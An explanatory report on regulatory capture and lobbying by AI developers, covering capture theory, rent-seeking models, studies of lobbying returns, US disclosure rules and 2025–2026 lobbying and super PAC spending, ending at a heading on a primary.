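# Lobbying and regulatory capture by AI developers, and their effect on investment in safety

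## What regulatory capture, lobbying and safety work mean here

AI developers, like companies in most large industries, try to influence the laws that govern them. They meet legislators, hire former officials, spend money on elections and advise agencies on technical questions. They also decide how much to spend on preventing serious harm from their own systems. Critics worry that these political efforts leave less money, computing power and talent for safety. Some developers reply that they lobby for stricter rules, which would leave more for safety.

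Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the best-resourced are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta.

### Regulatory capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture in AI as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

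Suppose engineers from an AI company tell a legislative committee that a draft testing rule measures the wrong thing, and the committee fixes it. The company's influence improved the law, so the case fails the first half of the test. Wei and colleagues think some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold. Now suppose a legislature drops a sound safety bill because its members quarreled over an unrelated budget. The result may please the companies and leave the public worse off, but it is an ordinary policy failure because nobody in the industry caused it.

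Other definitions are broader or narrower. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Under that definition, the engineers who fixed the testing rule took part in capture, so many cases would qualify and the label alone would give little reason to object to them.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a much more demanding standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as regulation consistently or repeatedly moving away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own "intent and action". Anyone alleging capture should first give an account of the public interest that an opponent could show to be wrong, then show that policy shifted away from that interest towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry acted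 deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that a company had a motive or gained from the policy is not enough.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He predicted that the commission would lean more towards the railroads' view as it got older. The letter contains no evidence of what the commission went on to do, only a prediction by one man with an interest in the outcome. Scholars have nevertheless cited it ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Similarly, a leaked lobbying plan from an AI company could establish intent, but it would take other evidence to show that the plan worked and that the public was worse off as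 a result.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high bar will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnosis is currently the more common error. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the policy or replaced it entirely.

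The public interest is the hardest part of any of these definitions to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that one possible test is whether special interests have bent policy away from the purpose of the statutes Congress has passed. This works well for an agency with an old and clear mandate, but much less well when the dispute is over whether to pass a statute at all, as it often is with AI. Carpenter and Moss add that when elected legislators loosen rules, it is less likely to be capture than when an agency does so, because legislators have to face the voters. Capture of AI policy may therefore be harder to establish than the frequency of the accusation suggests, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

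### Rules that are too weak and rules that keep rivals out

Capture can make rules stricter or looser. In the older theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, some companies want regulation because it keeps newcomers out. If a licence to train large AI models cost $50 million, a giant company could easily afford it, but a start-up might not. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. They contrast it with "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules made looser, cheaper to obey or less strictly enforced than the public interest requires.

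In AI debates, "regulatory capture" usually has Stigler's meaning, as Wei and colleagues observe, although the academic literature now also covers corrosive capture. The two kinds can have opposite effects on safety spending. Corrosive capture removes a reason to spend. Capture in Stigler's sense can create an entry barrier of expensive safety tests, which might make every surviving company spend more, even while the lack of competition hurts customers.

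Raising rivals' costs is similar to creating an entry barrier, but milder. A company gains an advantage by supporting rules that burden its competitors more than itself. For example, a company that already runs a certain test loses little when the law requires it, while competitors that don't run the test have to start.

Pre-emption, where a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, can serve as a tool of corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of two federal agencies that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and to federal thrifts, a type of savings institution. Pre-emption is not capture in itself. It would protect people better if the federal standard were more demanding than the state laws it replaced, but a weaker standard would lower protection across the whole country. Wei and colleagues include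 poor federal policy that displaces state policy among their examples of what capture can produce.

### Rent, rent-seeking and crowding out

Economists use the term "rent" to explain why companies get involved in politics. Rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Suppose a town licenses only one ice-cream van for its beach. The owner would keep coming for $200 a day but makes $500 because there is no competition, so $300 of that is rent.

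Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain or protect rents through politics instead of by producing something of value. It is rent-seeking if the owner pays a consultant $5,000 to persuade the council not to issue a second licence, because the money doesn't provide people on the beach with any more ice cream.

Crowding out happens when one use of money or staff leaves less for another. If the owner would otherwise have spent the consultant's $5,000 fee on a new freezer, the fee crowds out the freezer. But if the owner could easily borrow the money for a freezer, the fee may crowd out nothing. Access to capital also matters for AI developers, since a company that can easily raise more does not have to choose between a lobbyist and a safety researcher in the way that a company with a fixed budget does.

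Lobbying is not always rent-seeking. Suppose the owner asks the council to require hygiene inspections for every food van. The owner might want to protect the bathers, or hope that a rival fails, or quite possibly both, and an outsider would struggle to tell.

### Lobbying and what US records leave out

Lobbying means direct contact with lawmakers or officials to influence policy. Wei and colleagues list 15 channels of influence, and lobbying is part of one they call advocacy. Another is the revolving door, in which people move between government posts and the companies those posts oversee. Several others are forms of information capture, the influence an industry gains because regulators depend on it for facts and expertise.

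The figures that newspapers print for US lobbying spending come from reports filed under a federal law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains who must register. A company with its own lobbyists must register if its lobbying costs exceed, or are expected to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that brings in more than $3,500 a quarter. A person counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one contact with a covered official and spend at least 20 percent of their time for the client on lobbying over any three-month period.

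Each quarter, the company gives a good-faith estimate of its lobbying spending, to the nearest $10,000. It also names its lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. The spending is reported as a single total, not broken down by issue, so for a company like Google or Meta it covers AI together with everything else the company lobbies about.

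The total includes research and preparation, the cost of a chief executive's trip to Washington even if the executive does not count as a lobbyist, the part of trade association dues that goes to lobbying, and fees to outside lobbying firms. Because those fees are already included, adding the outside firms' reported income to the company's own figure counts the same money twice.

The omissions are large, however. Under the standard method, a company leaves out what it pays for advertising space, even when the advertisements urge citizens to contact their representatives. It also leaves out lobbying of state governments, except for work that also served a federal effort. Companies may choose to report under definitions from the tax code instead, but they must then include state lobbying and appeals to the public, so two companies could do the same things and report different sums.

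A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its campaign spending does not appear in the quarterly lobbying totals.

### Safety work

Safety work is research, engineering, testing and monitoring that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm might come from an accident, misuse, or misaligned behaviour, in which a system pursues something its developers did not intend. Examples of safety work include checking before release whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and monitoring what AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do inside a company's network so that dangerous actions can be blocked.

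A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents accidents and also makes a better product, so measures of investment in safety depend on how such research is classified. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety work received roughly 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing during one sample week in July 2026. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had classified computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

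How much that choice matters depends on how much work serves both purposes, which can't be determined from the two percentages. If a further 10 per cent of the computing had served both equally, another reasonable rule would have put the safety share at 16 per cent, and splitting that work evenly would have given 11. Computing is also an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research relies more on people than on machines. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this limitation. The company also classified the work itself, although its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

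The border between safety and security is also disputed. Writers on AI sometimes use the two words interchangeably. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) try to separate them in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, and explain how a failure of one can cause a failure of the other. For example, a security lapse might let a thief copy a model and strip out its safeguards, and the harm that followed would be a safety problem. It is reasonable to count protecting a model from such theft as safety work, but not protecting the company's billing records.

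The other field that borders safety work is AI ethics, which covers issues such as fairness and bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps more than 6,000 papers and finds that the two research communities work mostly separately, with fragile links between them. If a company cut its work on reducing bias in hiring tools and expanded its work on weapons risks, observers from the two communities might disagree about whether it was now doing more to prevent harm.

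### Four ways that politics could affect safety spending

Political activity reduces safety spending if that spending is lower than it would have been without the activity. Comparing it with last year's budget would not show this, because a fast-growing company may double its safety budget and still spend less than it would have under a stricter law. Political activity could reduce safety spending in four ways.

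The money AI developers spend on lobbyists' fees and donations to super PACs could in principle have paid for safety research. This spending crowds out safety research only if the company's budget is too tight to fund both and the money would otherwise have gone to safety rather than, say, chips or marketing.

Lobbying uses skilled people. Policy teams and laboratories both value someone who understands how AI models fail, and a researcher who spends a week preparing testimony loses that week for experiments. Extra money solves this less easily if few people have the skills. However, the testimony might lead to a better safety rule.

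**Lobbying changes the rules that give companies a financial reason to invest in safety.** A company has more reason to test its models if the law requires tests, or if a court would make it pay for damage its models cause. Lobbying that removes such a duty makes it cheaper to neglect safety. Safety spending falls as a result only if the lobbying changed the rule, the rule would have required something the company was not already going to do, and the company does less without the rule.

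**Lobbying can win rules that raise safety spending.** Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the company supported several recent state laws requiring developers to describe their safety practices publicly, and that governments now need to play a larger part. Support for a law is not evidence that the law changes budgets, and a requirement to describe safety practices does not oblige developers to pay for better ones. But a law that did raise safety spending would also raise it at companies that had lobbied against the law.

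A dollar of political spending can directly displace at most a dollar of safety spending. But the effect of changing the rules isn't limited by the amount spent, because a fairly cheap lobbying campaign could alter what every developer in a jurisdiction has to do, including those that took no part in it.

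## Why large, concentrated profits lead firms to seek political influence

A company can gain far more from a rule change than it spends lobbying for it. The public also gains and loses from rules, and it has nearly all the votes, yet companies so often get their way. Economists explain this by looking at how a policy's gains and losses are spread.

### Small groups with a lot at stake

Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $10 and brings each of five companies $200 million. The households lose $1 billion in total and the companies gain the same amount. But a household that spent an evening reading about the rule would probably give up more than $10 worth of time. And if other households campaigned against the rule and won, a household that hadn't contributed would still save its $10, which economists call free-riding.

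The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that free-riding is worst in large groups, where one member's contribution makes almost no difference and nobody notices if it is missing. In a group of five companies, it is easy to see which have paid, and each has enough at stake to hire lobbyists even if the others do nothing. According to ProMarket (2021), George Stigler adopted Olson's conclusion that compact groups of producers would organise better than consumers.

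In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. In his account, political parties supply regulation in return for votes and resources. An industry can offer campaign contributions, fundraising help or jobs for party workers. A politician who refuses requests from ten large industries gives each of them a reason to back an opponent, while most of the voters who benefited will never hear about the refusals.

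Stigler listed four things that industries want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes or in favor of complementary products, and fixed prices. He thought that industries usually prefer entry control to cash because a subsidy would attract new firms that take a share of it. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry equally well. Refiners kept the quotas because they would have had to split a cash subsidy with every new refinery.

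Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where the average rail journey was longer, so that trucks threatened the railroads less. He also tested whether states licensed an occupation sooner if it was larger or more concentrated in cities. More than half of those estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted the results were not robust. The part of his theory that matters most for AI is that more concentrated industries can put more resources into a campaign for legislation, which he called only a plausible conjecture.

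George Stigler's article became the founding text of capture theory, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). A critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cites the line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman amended the theory by giving consumers more weight. In his model, a politician sets a regulated price to win as much support as possible. Raising the price pleases producers but annoys consumers, so the politician stops when a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. This price is normally lower than the one a monopolist would choose, because a small cut from the profit-maximizing price pleases consumers while barely reducing the industry's profit.

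Peltzman's model predicts that regulation will be a compromise. Applied to AI, it suggests that a law on testing models would be stricter than developers want but weaker than attentive voters want, and would become stricter if more voters paid attention. The model also allows for regulation that does some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later view that rules may improve health or safety overall and still favour large companies. One of his examples is drug approval, where established companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can.

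### The cost of competing for a rent

Stigler and Peltzman focused mainly on who wins political favours, while Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger drew attention to what people spend trying to win them.

If a legal monopoly lets a company charge its customers an extra $1 billion, that money is transferred from the customers to the company. Economists used to count only the purchases that customers gave up because of the higher price as a loss to society, not the transfer itself. Tullock objected that companies will use real resources to obtain or keep such a transfer, including the work of lawyers and lobbyists who could have been doing something useful instead.

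Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), applied the same reasoning to import licences. Some governments gave manufacturers licences in proportion to the capacity of their factories, so a manufacturer could profit from building a bigger factory even if its existing machines stood idle and the total number of licences never changed. Krueger argued that even a bribe may not be a pure transfer, because people will spend years qualifying for official jobs if officials can collect large bribes.

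Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds were worth 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15 percent of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) points out that she estimated the value of the licences, which is an upper limit on what people spent competing for them. Writers sometimes mistakenly quote such figures as the cost of rent-seeking.

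Lobbying can take people away from research even when it achieves nothing. If two AI companies hire former safety researchers to argue for opposite versions of a bill and their efforts cancel out, the law stays the same, but those people haven't spent that time on research for either company.

### Tullock's contest

Tullock later proposed a simple model of how much competitors would spend. In the model, n identical firms compete in a lottery for a rent worth R. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and no firm gets its money back.

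If a firm spends x and all the others together spend Y, its expected profit is Rx/(x + Y) − x. It should keep spending until another dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when RY/(x + Y)² = 1. Because the firms are identical, they all spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x. Substituting this into the condition gives:

x = R(n − 1)/n²

With five firms and a rent of $1 billion, each firm spends $1 billion × 4/25, or $160 million. Together they spend $800 million. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $200 million, so its expected profit is $40 million.

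No firm can do better by changing its spending while the others keep theirs the same. If one firm raised its spending from $160 million to $170 million, its chance of winning would rise from 20 percent to just under 21 percent, adding about $9.9 million to its expected winnings, less than the extra $10 million it spent. If it cut its spending to $150 million, it would save $10 million but lose about $10.1 million in expected winnings. All five would be better off if they agreed to spend $1 million each, but each could then gain by breaking the agreement and spending more.

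More competitors use up more of the rent. Two firms would spend $500 million in total, and twenty would spend $950 million.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The most important is that money has a strong effect on the outcome. The results also assume that the firms value the prize equally, know its value, choose their spending at the same time, are risk-neutral and can all raise the money. Finally, there must be exactly one winner, the size of the prize must not depend on the spending, and nobody outside the industry can be lobbying against awarding it.

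A more general version of the model relaxes that last assumption by raising each firm's spending to a power r before calculating its share. When r is low, extra spending has little effect on who wins. Each firm spends rR(n − 1)/n², provided r is not too high. If r is 0.05, the five firms spend $8 million each instead of $160 million, and the total falls to $40 million. Firms can therefore spend little on politics even when the prize is very large.

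### Why companies spend so little on politics

Actual political spending is much closer to the $40 million than to the $800 million. Tullock asked in 1972 why there was so little money in American politics, and Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) showed in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that the question still applied. Candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, when the federal government was spending $2 trillion a year. Defence companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million that year, and the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from defence contractors.

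The comparison exaggerates the prize, because a contractor has to build something for the money. But even if only 5 percent of the $134 billion was rent, the prize was still $6.7 billion, about 500 times the donations.

Legal limits on donations do not explain the gap. At the time, companies gave to candidates mainly through political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary donations from people such as a company's managers. A PAC could give a candidate up to $10,000 over a two-year election cycle, but the average contribution was $1,700, and 40 percent of the 500 largest US companies had no PAC.

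One explanation is that donations have little effect on how politicians vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC donations changed votes in Congress. In about three out of four instances, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position. They then analysed how members of the House of Representatives voted between 1978 and 1994 on issues important to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In the simplest analysis, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's voting score by at most 2 points out of 100, whereas a change of party changed it by more than 30. When they compared the same members over time, the effect of donations disappeared. They concluded that most campaign donations resemble gifts to charity, made because people care about politics, and that companies have little leverage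 because candidates can raise money from individuals.

Another possible explanation is free-riding. A company that pays to elect friendly legislators also helps its competitors, so each company has a reason to let the others pay.

Getting a politician's attention may also be cheap. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that donors paid around $10,000 for an hour of a legislator's time. Access lets a company make its case, which may be all it needs if its information is useful. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what they gave through PACs. Ansolabehere (2013), in *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?*, adds that in some theoretical models a single company can get a lot for very little because many politicians compete for its support. But such bargains should attract more donors, and most companies still don't give.

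The evidence on votes predates super PACs, which arrived in 2010, so it provides little information about the effects of unlimited election spending. It also does not measure influence over which bills reach a vote and what they contain.

### What lobbying returns

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009). It examines a 2004 law that temporarily let US multinationals bring home foreign earnings at a maximum tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. The benefit was unusually easy to measure because companies disclosed the sums involved in their audited accounts. According to an extract from the working paper in Manufacturing Holdings' *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), 93 companies spent $282.7 million lobbying for the tax break and saved $62.5 billion,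 or about $220 for every dollar spent. One of them, the drug maker Eli Lilly, disclosed $8.52 million of lobbying and saved more than $2 billion, according to *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

The $220 return is the whole tax saving divided by the whole cost of lobbying, so it doesn't show that another dollar of lobbying would have earned another $220. It also attributes the entire tax break to lobbying, though Congress might have passed one anyway. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes how a trade ruling had pushed Congress to repeal an export subsidy, which freed about $50 billion just as an election was approaching and politicians wanted to help business.

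Companies that did not lobby could use the same low rate. The 93 lobbying companies brought home 70 percent of the $298 billion in the sample. The others brought home about $90 billion, which would have saved them roughly $27 billion at the same rate of saving, without any lobbying that the researchers identified. A company deciding whether to lobby should compare its position with theirs.

The 22,000 percent return comes from a lobbying campaign that succeeded. A typical return would also have to include failures, such as a company that spends $5 million lobbying for a tax break that never passes and loses the full amount. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do firms lobby?*, 2009) that nobody knows whether a 22,000 percent return is normal.

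Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of extra lobbying spending. Companies with a lot of money abroad had more reason to lobby and more tax to save, so a simple comparison could mistake the effect of having foreign cash for the effect of lobbying. To separate the two, the study used the political views of the member of Congress to whom each company had historically given the most. A company with a conservative ally should need to spend less to win support for a tax cut, but the ally's views should not otherwise affect how much money the company brings home. With this method, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings for the median company, roughly a seventh of the earlier figure. Chen and colleagues regard the new estimate as an upper bound. It comes from one law that passed, so it can't measure how much lobbying improved the law's chances.

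*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) covers all 538 energy policies in the non-budget bills of the 2007–2008 Congress, not just the 45 that became law. Companies report only their total lobbying spending, so Kang used a model of competing industry groups to estimate how much they spent on each policy and what that spending achieved.

On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only about 0.05 percentage points. The estimated return was still 137 to 152 percent, because the policies were worth so much. To the coal group, for example, the average policy was worth about $802 million, so changing its chances by 0.1 percentage points would be worth around $800,000. The group spent an average of about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on.

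Kang's estimates also suggest that it is easier to stop a policy than to pass one. Under the most favourable conditions, $3 million spent by a single group raised a policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points, while the same sum spent against a policy lowered that chance by 1.2 points. The 1.2-point estimate is very uncertain, and Kang notes that the difference may disappear under another version of the model.

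The estimated returns also depend on the model's assumptions. Kang inferred each policy's value partly by assuming that companies choose their lobbying sensibly, so the study is weak evidence that they do. It also takes the list of proposed policies as given, so it misses any success lobbyists have in keeping an idea out of every bill. Kang warns against applying the numbers to other fields, but the general reasoning is useful for AI. A developer that expected a law to cost it $10 billion could justify spending $50 million against it if that lowered the chance of passage by more than half a percentage point.

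Two studies of other settings found returns between these extremes. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* examined universities seeking earmarks, sums that Congress sets aside for a named recipient. Universities got $11 to $17 for each dollar of lobbying if their senator sat on the committee that controls spending, and $20 to $36 if their House member sat on the equivalent committee. Universities with neither got a return of about zero. Kang thinks the method may overstate returns because it assumes that universities get nothing if they don't lobby.

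*The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying* (Borisov, Goldman and Gupta, 2014) studied share prices when the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribery in 2006, which made lobbying harder for everyone. For each extra $100,000 a company had spent on lobbying over the previous three years, it lost about $1.2 million in value. Investors evidently thought lobbying was worth more than it cost, although they may have been wrong. The paper also found signs that some of the value came from unethical practices.

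The size of the stakes seems to affect who lobbies. Rode and co-authors estimated how much the Waxman-Markey bill, a US climate bill of 2009–2010, would have changed the value of different companies. Companies with larger estimated changes spent more on lobbying over the bill.

### Expected profits and rents in AI

Epoch AI counts only five frontier developers as best-resourced, so free-riding should be less of a problem for them than it was for Stigler's truckers or barbers. They also expect very large profits, but expected profits are not the same as rents, and only some of the profits depend on politics.

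A developer that sells $20 billion of AI services a year and spends $21 billion makes no profit, so its revenue doesn't show that it earns any rent. Its investors may accept the loss because they hope for large profits later. Part of those profits would be the compensation they required for the risk of losing everything. Another part might come from a technical lead that rivals have yet to match. Neither part requires political help. A law that kept new competitors out could increase profits further, and spending money to obtain that law would be clear rent-seeking.

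Large advance spending on computing can create rents even for a developer without a monopoly. Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion on a data centre that costs $1 billion a year to run and brings in $4 billion. It will keep the centre open as long as it earns more than $1 billion a year, so the other $3 billion is a rent by the usual definition. Economists call this a quasi-rent, because investors needed to expect it before they would pay for the building. A rule that delayed the developer's next model by three months could cost it $750 million of that income. Even if the developer barely covered its costs over the life of the building, it would have a strong reason to lobby against the delay, whether or not the rule prevented harm.

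Stigler's list helps identify where political rents might arise. Requiring a licence to train large models would control entry. Restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would weaken a substitute. Cheaper electricity for data centres would help AI developers as subsidised airports helped airlines. Price-fixing seems less likely, since Stigler thought it impractical when products differ a lot in quality.

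### Benefits that developers share and benefits that one keeps

If a government offers an exclusive contract, the winning developer keeps the benefit, a case that Tullock's contest describes fairly well. In that model, five developers competing for a contract worth $1 billion in rent would spend a total of $800 million if money strongly affected the choice.

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws would benefit every developer that wanted weaker rules, including those that spent nothing on lobbying. Suppose pre-emption is worth $200 million to each of five developers, or $1 billion in all, and would cost a single opposing group $200 million. Suppose also that the developers' chance of success equals their share of total spending by both sides. Each developer weighs its spending against only its own $200 million, so the five together spend no more than one would alone, which is $50 million. The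 opponents also spend $50 million, so each side has an even chance.

If the developers act together, perhaps through a trade association or a jointly funded super PAC, they take the full $1 billion into account. They then spend about $139 million, the opponents cut their spending to about $28 million, and the chance of pre-emption rises to 83 percent. An organisation that collects money from every member can therefore make a large difference to the outcome, even in a small industry. One company with most of the industry's revenue could have a similar effect, because it would gain enough to pay for the campaign alone.

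AI developers do not all want the same rules, as Anthropic's support for some state laws shows. When they disagree, some of their lobbying spending cancels out, and some may go towards raising rivals' costs.

AI developers' customers include large businesses as well as scattered households. Stigler expected an occupation to struggle to get a licensing law if its customers were a few large employers, who would notice the cost and organise against it. Large businesses that buy AI services could likewise oppose a law that threatened to raise prices. They have much less reason to resist a law that weakens safety rules, especially if it makes the services cheaper and most of the added risk falls on other people.

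## Spending on lobbying and elections

OpenAI and Anthropic spent little on lobbying the US government in 2023. According to PowerMap (2026), OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 that year to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 Anthropic spent $3.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*. OpenAI spent just under $3 million, according to a count by the campaign group Issue One reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Both companies then set new records in each of the first three quarters of 2026. But groups linked to the AI industry spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections than either company spent on lobbying.

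### Federal lobbying

The older technology companies were already spending millions on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, when Meta spent $5.1 million, Google $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Their budgets have grown much more slowly since then. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models, started late and tripled its spending in a single quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*.

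For 2026, the table also draws on Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, and Infobae. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash means these reports give no figure for that quarter.

| Company | Q3 2023 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.99 | – |
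| Google | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | – | 2.69 | – |
| Nvidia | – | 1.9 | – | about 1.4 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | at least 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | – | – | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Much of this lobbying has little to do with AI safety. Early in 2026, Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety, copyright, chips and workforce training, and Microsoft lobbied on subjects including tax and software patents. Anthropic lobbied on defence procurement and "acceptable use policy" while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

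Filings for the third quarter of 2026 mention safety more directly. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, OpenAI's subjects included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic listed export controls, AI provisions in a children's safety bill, and a bill that would make data centre developers pay their electricity costs. Nvidia's subjects included export controls and 6G networks. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company doesn't have to reveal whether it supports or opposes each part of a bill it lists.

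Nvidia reported spending $40,000 more on lobbying than Anthropic in the third quarter, but the two totals cover different activities. Infobae reports that Nvidia used the definitions in the tax code, while Anthropic and OpenAI used those in the lobbying law, so only Nvidia's total has to include state lobbying and appeals to the public. Nobody outside Nvidia can tell how much these activities added to its total.

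Outside groups' totals can be misleading too. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, estimated that the three companies spent a total of $7.5 million that quarter, but their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but different methods wouldn't change the sum of three published figures. The watchdog may have counted payments to outside lobbying firms twice, since the companies' totals already include them.

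Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Much of that may have come from companies that use AI or fear it. As early as 2023, Coca-Cola and the big American sports leagues listed AI in their lobbying filings.

### The two election networks

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, which wants stricter safeguards, launched a few months later to oppose it.

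The Leading the Future network has Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. The Public First network has Jobs and Democracy for Democratic races and Defending Our Values for Republican ones. These committees pay for advertisements, text messages and leaflets, which voters may not realise are connected to AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that called a congressional candidate, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 airing it.

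The networks' policies overlap more than their rivalry suggests, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Both support some safeguards, especially for children. Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on transparency about AI safety. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, would accept federal pre-emption of state laws if Congress passed comprehensive rules. The networks disagree mainly about how demanding a federal law should be before it replaces state laws.

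### Company money and personal money

Much of Leading the Future's money comes from individuals. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. The group also received a corporate donation from Perplexity, an AI search company.

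Brockman gave $25 million of his own money in 2026 and backed out of giving another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit. His donations do not come out of OpenAI's safety budget, but employees still saw them as the company's concern.

Anthropic donated $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs. According to Anthropic (2026), neither donation can be used to influence an election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs, as Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports.

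Anthropic's first donation to Public First could not be used to influence elections, but for months journalists assumed it would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First by making it look better able to defend its candidates than it was.

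The restriction does not fully separate Anthropic's money from elections. If Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can save other donors' money for campaigns. Tax rules also prevent such a nonprofit from making electoral work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that electoral work must stay below half of its spending. Spending $40 million on education could therefore allow almost $40 million of electoral work paid for by other donors. Some education also looks a lot like campaigning. For example, Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards.

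### The Alex Bores primary

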